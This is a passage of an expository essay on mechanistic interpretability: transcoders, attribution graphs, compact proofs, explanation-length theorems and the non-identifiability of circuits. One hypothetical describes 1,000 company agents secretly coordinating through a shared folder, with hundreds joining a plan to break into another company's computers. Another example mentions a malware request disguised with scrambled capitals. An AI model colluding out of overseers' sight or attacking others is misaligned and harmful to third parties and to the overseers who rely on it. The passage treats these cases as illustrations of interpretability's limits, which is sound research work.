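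Someone who agrees with Kaplan that more accurate detail makes a better explanation can reasonably reply that lacking the merits on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list doesn't make the weights a worse explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi justify the list by saying that these merits are signs of truth, so that a simpler explanation is more likely to be correct, other things being equal. This is a reason to prefer the simpler of two theories when either might be false. But nobody doubts that the weights describe the network correctly, so simplicity isn't needed as evidence here. At most, the missing merits show that the weights would be a poor hypothesis if researchers had to guess them.

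The reply succeeds against that justification but does not answer the other objection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a highly complex abstraction of a network would be pointless, since the network itself already counts as a causal model if simplicity doesn't matter. Researchers who have the weights still want an explanation, so they evidently want something the weights don't provide. Rice's account of explanation would suggest that they want to know which of the billions of steps make no difference to a given behaviour. For any network large enough to be interesting, the weights are the best explanation if explaining requires only a true and complete account of the causes, but not if it also includes picking out what matters.

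### What running a copy cannot predict

The weights also have limits as a predictor. Running a copy of them gives the right output for any input someone tries, but many questions about AI systems concern more inputs than anyone can try, or inputs that nobody has yet.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect the straightforward explanation with a brute-force proof. To prove how often the addition network is right, someone can run it on all 12,769 pairs and count the correct answers. The result is exact and takes a computer very little time to produce. But checking by brute force whether a language network would reveal a certain password in reply to *any* prompt of ten tokens would mean trying all $10^{50}$ prompts. At a trillion prompts per second, that would take about $10^{38}$ seconds, more than $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe. Ten tokens make only a short sentence, and real prompts can be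 thousands of times longer.

A shorter account of the mechanism can sometimes cover all the inputs at once. In the trigonometric formula for the addition network, the score of a candidate answer $c$ depends only on the remainder of $a+b-c$ after division by 113. Checking that, of the 113 possible remainders, 0 gives the highest score therefore proves the formula correct for all 12,769 input pairs. This result carries over to the network only if the part of the scores that the formula misses is too small to change which answer scores highest. A method called compact proofs turns explanations into guarantees of this kind. Ideally, a guarantee is close to the network's true performance and takes little computation to check, but these aims conflict. The brute-force proof is the extreme case, giving a tight guarantee that takes a great deal of computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that more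 faithful explanations allow tighter guarantees that take less computation to check, but that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

When researchers cannot try every input, they can test a sample, but a sample is likely to miss rare outputs. If an output occurs with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

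$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Detecting an output that occurs once in a billion samples requires about 3 billion samples. At a thousand per second, that would take about five weeks. A test with a million samples would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

By the same formula, if a million samples contain no example of some harmful output, researchers can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3 in a million. A product that answers 100 million prompts a day could still give that output up to about 300 times a day. The bound holds only if the test prompts are like the ones users send, and some users deliberately look for unusual prompts. Researchers can estimate the probability of some rare outputs without observing one, but this takes more than running the copy and counting.

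Forecasting what an AI product will do next month is also difficult because its inputs don't exist yet. Shmueli's forecaster could not predict next month's airfares without next month's oil price, and someone with a perfect copy of a network still needs next month's prompts, web pages and tool results. The copy can be used to predict how the network would respond to given inputs, but predicting what it will actually do also requires a model of its users and surroundings, which are much more like an ecologist's targets than like electrons.

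Many people who want predictions also have no copy of the network, because companies that sell access to large networks often keep the weights private. These outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies. Levins's first reason applies to them again, since they can't obtain the parameters. They are better off than most ecologists, because they can run prompts on the target itself as often as they can afford. But they can't change an activation inside it to test a hypothesis about its mechanism, and the company may replace the network with a new version between tests. Parker's point that a model is adequate only for particular users applies here, since outsiders can't use a file that would serve the developer perfectly.

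Retraining is a problem even for researchers who have the file. The addition network's weights after 5,000 passes through the training data reproduce its mistakes at that stage, but running them on more pairs wouldn't show that the network would later learn to add. To find that out, someone would need to continue the training, using the same data and procedure. Training is also a computation, so a model that included the whole process could predict the later network. For a very large network, however, the prediction might take as much computation as the training itself, and the researcher would by then have built the network they wanted to predict. Forecasting with less computation requires a theory of how training changes networks, which a copy of one network at one moment doesn't provide.

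A copy of an AI system predicts the system's behaviour least well when AI systems interact with each other. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through tools, such as programs and web pages. When agents can exchange messages, each one's output becomes part of another's input, so running a copy of one agent alone shows only what it would do without the others. Suppose a company gives 1,000 agents the same task and intends each to work alone. The agents find a folder they can all write to and start leaving messages there. One agent posts a plan to break into another company's computers, and several hundred others join in.

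The company has the weights of all its agents, but running any one of them in real isolation would produce none of those messages. To predict the break-in by running copies, its researchers would have to run many agents together and include the shared folder, which they did not know about. Similarly, ecologists who looked on land for the cause of the missing dragonflies left out the fish in the ponds.

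## How well simplified mechanistic accounts predict a network

A copy of a network gives exact outputs, but nobody can follow its steps. Interpretability researchers therefore build a second computation whose parts people can read, and measure how closely it matches the network. Nanda and colleagues worked out such a computation by hand for the addition network. Language networks are far too large for that, so researchers now train the readable version and do only the last stages by hand.

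### How researchers build one

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this for a small research network with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial network. Single neurons are hard to use in an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. The researchers instead look for *features*, patterns of activity that mostly stand for one thing each, such as the word "digital" or a sum ending in 5. They proceed in five steps.

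1. They find sparse features. Each layer of a language network has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and usually a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers train a *transcoder*, a separate computation that reads what goes into the MLPs and tries to reproduce what comes out. It has a huge stock of features, but only a few may be active on any one token.
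2. They put the transcoder in place of every MLP. The result is a replacement model, which runs like the network but does part of the work with readable features.
3. They correct it for one prompt. They run the real network on that prompt, record what the transcoder misses at each layer and token, and add it back as a fixed *error term*. They also freeze the attention at the values it had in that run.
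4. They trace the connections. With attention frozen, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows, so they delete whatever has little influence on the output.
5. They label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group together those that play a similar role.

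Training the transcoder means minimising

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell} - \mathbf y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert \mathbf w_i^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $\mathbf y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's output in layer $\ell$, $\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's attempt at it, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf w_i^{\ell}$ holds the weights through which that feature acts on later layers, and $c$ is a constant. The left-hand sum penalises inaccuracy and the other penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives a more readable and less accurate transcoder, so this one number fixes how much accuracy the researchers give up.

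For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku contains a circuit with several parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, going from a feature for "6 plus 9" to one for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at roughly 92. Together, the paths produce the answer 95.

The error terms guarantee that the corrected version reproduces the network's output on the prompt it was built for, so this agreement is no evidence for the account. A transcoder full of useless features would match equally well once the researchers had added back everything it missed. Evidence has to come from running the replacement model uncorrected, from measuring how much the error terms contribute to the output, or from interventions.

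### Agreement of outputs

The simplest test is whether the uncorrected replacement model predicts the same next token as the network. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer network, with 10 million features, did so about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the network had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The transcoder's average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%, but errors compound from layer to layer. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average error of 21.7%.

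A less strict test measures how much of the influence on the output comes from error terms. The *replacement score* counts only unbroken chains of features from the prompt's tokens to the output, while the *completeness score* gives partial credit. On one example prompt, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. An earlier design, in which each feature acts on a single layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt.

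Deleting parts of the graph lowers completeness further. These are the figures for one prompt that the network completes with an acronym, where a node is mostly a feature active at a particular token:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the number of nodes from 236 to 137 reduces predictive accuracy very little. Below 137, each deleted node reduces it more. Even 27 nodes are a lot for a reader to keep in mind for a single token of output.

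*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a comparable score for a network with about 33 million weights that writes simple English stories. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. Its fidelity at a layer is 1 if substituting the reconstruction doesn't worsen the network's performance, and 0 if it worsens performance as much as removing that layer's features. Fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one might do better, but the decline with depth matches how errors accumulate in Anthropic's replacement models.

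### Agreement after interventions

A replacement model could match the network's outputs but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to interventions as the network does. Comparing their responses tests representational fidelity.

When researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in "36+59=", Haiku answered 98. This fits the graph rather well, because the paths for the size of the sum still indicated an answer in the nineties, and the last digit was the one that comes from adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph predicted the general effect of the suppressions, but not reliably the exact answer.

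They also tested the graphs systematically by deleting features from the network over 20 prompts and recording how later features changed. The correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means that the graph ranks all the effects in the right order. In another test, they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the network. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). Several layers later, the responses matched much less well, especially in size.

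Larger transcoders matched the network's outputs better, but they seemed to respond slightly less faithfully to interventions and made larger errors about the size of effects. The difference in the direction of effects was small, and the researchers suspect that much of the error in size comes from their simplified treatment of normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network. The result is weak evidence that representational and dynamical fidelity conflict, and it gives no reason to think that a better design could not improve both.

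The individual case studies look more successful than these averages, partly because the researchers used easier tests. They usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed. They also kept attention frozen. Under those conditions, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to appear, so only the later, indirect effects are a test of the account.

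The method fails on some prompts. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language network will continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the network attended to that word, which is the interesting part. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why the network refused. That prompt is out of distribution for the transcoder, and a safety team would most want explanations for unusual prompts like this one.

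### What happens when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features that explain a sentence stay the same when it is paraphrased. They studied sparse autoencoders, which encode activations as sparse features and reconstruct the same activations from them, and transcoders, on five small open-weight networks. For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one.

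Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the feature overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.27 in the worst layer, meaning that eight or nine features out of 20 were shared. When another network rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a newer network, had higher overlaps of 0.62 and 0.33. In one example, the original sentence activates features about cultivating a pathogen, but after a synonym replaces one word, the strongest features concern workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on those features would block the request in one wording and allow it in the other.

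A change of features counts against the replacement only if the network's own computation stayed the same, and the networks aren't stable either. A minor paraphrase changed the underlying network's own next-token prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the gap between the two directly. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP over a region $\mathcal H$ of possible activations if

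$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal H,$$

so that no single number in the two outputs ever differs by more than $\delta$. The region contains the activations that come from rewordings of a sentence, along with everything in between. Searching for bad cases shows that $\delta$ must be at least a certain size, and formal verification proves that it need not exceed another.

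For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so high that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features still allow a meaningful interpretation. They then retrained one layer's autoencoder with the verified gap as part of its objective. This cut the proven limit by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to an average of 14. Retraining made the autoencoder both more faithful and easier to read, so the original can't have reached the point where improving one requires sacrificing the other. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute most of this remaining instability to GPT-2 itself, which is reasonable now that the autoencoder tracks it closely.

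Guarantees that a circuit matches its network are still rare. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), most methods for finding circuits are heuristic, and a small perturbation can make a circuit stop matching its network. The paper offers an algorithm that finds circuits proven to be faithful to the network over a continuous range of inputs.

### Turning an account into a proof

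In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use mechanistic accounts to prove that a network's accuracy over *all* its inputs is at least some number $b$. They write a program that computes $b$ from the network's weights, and prove once that its output can never exceed the true accuracy $\bar s$. The proof for a particular network is this general proof plus a record of running the program on that network's weights. They judge a proof by its length, roughly the number of operations in the run, and by its tightness, $b/\bar s$.

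The networks studied were 151 tiny transformers, trained from different random starts to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check every one, and on average the networks got 99.92% of them right. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates, and the network then copies the number it attends to most.

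| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic: uses part of the account | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic: uses all of it | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |

The cubic proof relies on a fact about how attention combines its inputs. If a network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is right on the full input. The program therefore needs to check far fewer cases, which makes the proof about 4 million times shorter than a brute-force proof and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

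The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on how large a number is. It treats all sufficiently small numbers alike by assuming the most harmful case among them. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. An averaging trick limits the loss by splitting a quantity into its mean and a small deviation, and applying the worst-case assumption only to the deviation. Without it, the guarantee drops to about 35%.

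Across 102 ways of constructing such proofs, shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. Brute force, the most exact method, requires no understanding of the network, while the short proofs require a great deal. Part of this apparent trade-off between prediction and explanation reflects flaws in current accounts. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of equal length, some of which replace the network's pattern of attention with a single dominant component. This simplification is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the guarantees tended to be tighter where it was more accurate. In the group with the clearest trend, the simplification's accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variance in tightness. A more faithful account therefore improves the prediction without making the proof longer.

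The greatest obstacle is the part of the network that the account leaves unexplained, because a proof has to assume that this part causes as much error as it possibly could. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a real network.

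Later work applied the method to other networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare interpretations of the same kind of network, and preferred the one that gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs. Earlier accounts of networks like the addition network described the formula that the neurons end up computing but not how they compute it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that step as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate a smooth total, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method can grade any mechanistic explanation, whichever technique produced it.

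Researchers had written all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how, in principle, a trained crosscoder could supply the proof for any network. If $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ is the limit on the error at layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} \le K^{\ell}\,\varepsilon^{\ell-1} + \eta^{\ell},$$

where $K^{\ell}$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an error and $\eta^{\ell}$ is the new error that the crosscoder introduces there. Suppose, with invented figures, that every layer could triple an error and added 0.01 of its own. After ten layers the limit would be about 295, even if the real error never rose above 0.1. This is roughly what goes wrong. The method gives informative guarantees for a single MLP layer and none for a whole network, even one with 33 million weights.

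The same paper also measures a trade-off of the kind Levins described. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30% of a neuron's input, so a reader has to consider many others. The researchers raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy by penalising interactions between features during training. Further increases reduced accuracy, and at a share of 92% the reconstruction error was 25% larger.

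### The compression argument

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think better methods won't solve the problem. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that an advanced network's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can work with should be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the network's behaviour about a billionfold. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller network in the first place. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, that problem would have been solved long ago.

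They add that compression discards the wrong details. Much of a network's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those cases. They recommend studying AI systems from the top down instead, through patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without tracking individual molecules.

A network's size is weak evidence that it has no short description. One network trained to add has 226,000 weights, yet a formula with five cosines gives all its answers, so training can produce a network much larger than its task requires. The length of a network's description still depends on how complicated its task is, and recognising pedestrians or writing English is more complicated than adding.

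The usual reply is that a short account need only cover one behaviour, not the whole network. The InceptionV1 study that Crook and Kästner describe did this for curve detection. An attribution graph is narrower, covering a single output token. The full set of features can be large. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for a network of 2 billion weights would take about $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations on a billion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that implies some 60 billion parameters, thirty times as many as the network has. Such a transcoder does not compress the network, but it is readable because few features are active at once.

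The reply is right about the goal, but a single behaviour is harder to isolate than it sounds. The Anthropic researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to split the behaviour into even narrower features. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of the 70-billion-weight network Chinchilla, in which researchers needed months to find the parts involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly. An account of one behaviour therefore has to state when it applies, which means dealing with the edge cases after all.

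### A theorem about completely faithful explanations

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions can't all hold together: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation of the AI is interpretable, and that explanation is completely faithful.

- An AI system is any computable procedure, possibly using random numbers, that gives each output $y$ a probability $Q_A(y \mid x)$ for input $x$. This covers language networks and image generators.
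- Performance is the surprise $-\log Q_A(y \mid x)$ at the right output. It is near zero when the system gives that output a probability near 1.
- A *completely faithful explanation* is a text $e$ from which some program, fixed in advance, can work out the system's probabilities to any desired precision. Its length is $|e|$ characters.
- The complexity of the environment is the average of $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the right output $y$ when given $x$. This quantity is called conditional Kolmogorov complexity.

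They make no attempt to define interpretability itself. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, because people can read and remember only so much. For any input $x$, any output $y$ and any completely faithful explanation $e_x$ of the system's behaviour on $x$, the theorem states that

$$-\log Q_A(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log\big(L|e_x|+1\big) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c,$$

where $L$ is the largest number of bits needed for one character and $c$ is a constant that depends on neither the system nor the input. The same holds on average over all inputs and outputs.

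Such a bound holds because anyone with the explanation knows the probability of every possible answer, and can therefore assign short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones. An answer with probability $q$ needs a code of about $-\log_2 q$ bits. The explanation and the code together are a recipe for producing the answer, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such recipe. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

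Suppose a network has memorised a directory of a million names and gives the right seven-digit telephone number for each, and that the numbers are random. Each number takes about 23 bits to specify, so the theorem allows a very short explanation for a single name. The sentence "the network outputs 5550142" is a completely faithful explanation of what the network does on that prompt, and is hardly longer than the answer. In general, the minimum length that the theorem sets for explaining the network's behaviour on one input is at most the length of the output plus a constant.

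The limit becomes severe when an explanation has to cover everything. If we treat the list of all million names as one input and the list of numbers as one output, a completely faithful explanation needs about 23 million bits, or 3.3 million characters at 7 bits each. Suzuki and Wang use a reading speed of 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters per word, so reading the explanation would take about fifty hours. The weights are also a completely faithful explanation, though not necessarily the shortest. For a network with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, they would take about seven years to read without a break.

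The theorem's implications for real systems are limited by several assumptions. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can check how complex a chat system's environment is. Suzuki and Wang offer high complexity as a plausible hypothesis, since people failed for a long time to generate good text with anything smaller than a large network. The theorem does not apply in a simple environment. For example, the addition network has a short, complete explanation because a short program can do addition.

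Their definition of faithfulness also concerns outputs, so the rule "add modulo 113" counts as a completely faithful explanation of the addition network's answers, although it contains no mechanism. They point out that one can count the network's internal values as part of its output, in which case an explanation has to reproduce those values too.

### Does the limit apply to approximate explanations?

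The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on approximate explanations to future work. They conclude that researchers should stop aiming for complete faithfulness and instead explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for an application, and that regulators should expect every explanation to be incomplete.

If an approximate explanation gives a probability for every answer, it describes a predictor, even if that predictor differs from the network. It is a completely faithful explanation of that predictor, so the inequality applies to it. In a complex environment, a short explanation must therefore predict the right answers worse than a good network does. In the directory example, a text that gives only the first three digits of each number needs 10 bits per name instead of 23, but each bit it saves adds a bit of uncertainty to the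 prediction, which leaves the reader 13 bits short of the answer.

This trade-off is gradual and affects only predictions of the full output. "The network stores the numbers as a table and looks up each name" is a short explanation that doesn't predict any particular telephone number. But if it is true, a reader can use it to predict that every reply to a listed name will have seven digits, that damaging one entry will leave the others intact, and that the network will not have the number of anyone who isn't in the directory. The theorem does not rule out a short explanation that makes all such predictions correctly.

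The theorem supports one of the two premises in an in-principle argument for the claim about prediction and explanation. It shows that, in a complex enough environment, anything that predicts the outputs as well as a good network does must be long, regardless of who built it or how fast their computers are. The argument also needs the premise that the best explanation is short. The theorem assumes this, and someone who shares Kaplan's view of explanation would reject it.

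The theorem doesn't settle the argument over edge cases either, because it weights all missing bits equally, even though a single bit can separate a refusal from a harmful answer. An explanation could be nearly perfect on average and still fail on the few inputs that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. It might also predict most outputs badly but every refusal correctly.

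## When several mechanisms fit the same behaviour

Two detailed accounts of a network can predict all the same outputs but differ on what the parts inside do. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour in a given trained network passes the usual tests.

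### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. An explanation has to state which logic gates (operations such as AND, OR and NOT) the network combines to get XOR, and which neurons act as which gates. Researchers look for such explanations in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

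- *Find a circuit, then interpret it.* They cut the network down to some of its neurons and connections, ran the remainder as a network of its own, and kept every circuit that made no errors. They then gave each neuron in the circuit a gate, accepting any choice that was consistent with the activations from one layer to the next.
- *Fix an algorithm, then locate it.* They wrote down a formula for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, they ran the network on one input, copied the neurons' activations into a run on another input, and made the matching change in the formula. They accepted a candidate only if the network and the formula then gave the same output in every case.

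The circuit search found 85 error-free circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm search tried only two formulas, both of which fitted perfectly, and found 159 ways of placing them in the network.

These totals overstate the number of rival mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56, that fitted a similar network. One gives an output of 1 when "A or B" is true and "both" is false. Another gives 1 unless "both" or "neither" is true. These two formulas are logically equivalent, and they fit the same two neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. But the first formula also fits with a different neuron in the "A or B" role, and those two fits do disagree about which neuron computes "A or B".

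The circuit test is also lenient, because it shows that a circuit can compute XOR on its own once the rest of the network is removed, but not that it does so in the intact network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

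Nobody can list every explanation of a large language network, but two papers suggest that the ambiguity remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in language networks with up to 1.4 billion weights, a circuit-finding algorithm returned different but functionally interchangeable circuits for different inputs. Such circuits differ more in location than in mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of the neuron groups that researchers would normally report as the explanation. Alternative subsets were common when the network was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

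### Clock and Pizza

In the XOR experiments, many explanations fit one network. A different problem arises when several networks behave alike but have learned different mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the researchers named the Clock. Others used a method they named the Pizza. In these networks, the researchers had fixed the attention so that it treated both inputs alike.

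On a 12-hour clock face, the Clock method adds 1 and 3 by adding their angles, which gives the angle of 4. The Pizza method instead takes the point halfway between 1 and 3, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 (6 + 10 = 16, which is 4 on a clock), and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so a network can read off the answer from the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint.

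The method breaks down for pairs that face each other. Halfway between 5 and 11 is the centre, where all the lines cross. On a circle with frequency $w$, the score that each method gives to a candidate answer $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

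Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, so we can tell them apart by their scores but not by their answers. When Zhong and colleagues stripped the fixed-attention network down to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The stripped-down network got only 32.8% of the answers right, and its mistakes were concentrated at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula implies. With three circles it reached 91.4%, whereas the network with ordinary attention needed only three to reach 100%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula's 75% could have seemed a good fit, even though it was the wrong formula for this network.

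Zhong and colleagues turned one method into the other by changing how much of the ordinary attention they kept, and they think some networks in between combine the two. Many of their networks seem to have used neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed their strict test for arranging numbers in circles at all.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a similar result for another task. Thirty recurrent networks learned to track whether the number of 1s in their input so far was odd or even, all with 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that reliably carried this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

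### One algorithm or two?

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one procedure rather than as separate mechanisms. The procedure is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

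The theorem doesn't help with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which can't be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which neurons with a given frequency respond to a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle, and the groups from several frequencies overlap most strongly at the right answer. From this they derived that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found logarithmic growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which isn't prime, all three kinds tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly.

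In deeper transformers, fitting neurons after the first layer required a more complicated formula. McCracken and colleagues can't explain why adding depth or trainable embeddings makes networks switch from using every possible frequency to only a handful.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all the neurons that share a representation and analysed each group as a whole, across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that the two kinds of network have geometrically equivalent representations and run the same algorithm.

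The two kinds of network still differ in their scores even if they share an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with either of two data structures. One answer can cover how both kinds of small network manage modular addition, but explaining why a particular network is less sure about 5 + 11 than about 1 + 3 still requires the midpoint and the extra factor. Which mechanisms count as different therefore depends partly on how much detail the question requires, and people who disagree about "the" mechanism may be disagreeing about the level of detail.

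### Dead salmon

Some methods return explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

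The proposed control is simple. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and then to many networks of the same design with random weights. If $r$ out of $B$ random networks yield an explanation that fits at least as well as the real one, the chance of such a result without any learned mechanism is estimated as

$$\hat p = \frac{1+r}{B+1}.$$

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the threshold if none of them does as well as the trained one.

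The paper applies the control to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. At every layer of the language network BERT, probes detected whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised copies. For a word's part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. A third test used probes to predict where places are on the map from the activations of Pythia-160m, another language network. Much of this information was already present in the vectors that represent the words, before any layer had processed them, and a good deal of it survived a pass through random layers. The trained network's last layers still did clearly better than random ones, so the control did not account for the whole result.

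Most of these fits, unlike the salmon result, are not due to chance. A probe on a random network succeeds because the network's activations carry information about the words, even though no layer has learned to compute the property being probed. The probe's correct predictions therefore don't show that the network computes that property.

This control removes explanations that would fit an untrained network equally well. It doesn't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than they fit random ones, as with XOR. The paper treats this as the deeper problem and recommends that researchers who can't single out one explanation report every explanation that remains.

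### Narrowing the choice

A small example from the same paper shows what more interventions can do. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two internal parts $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Someone who looks only at inputs and outputs can explain the network's behaviour by $A$ alone, by $B$ alone or by both together, and all three explanations predict every output. Preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse here, because it rules out the correct one, which uses both parts, and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

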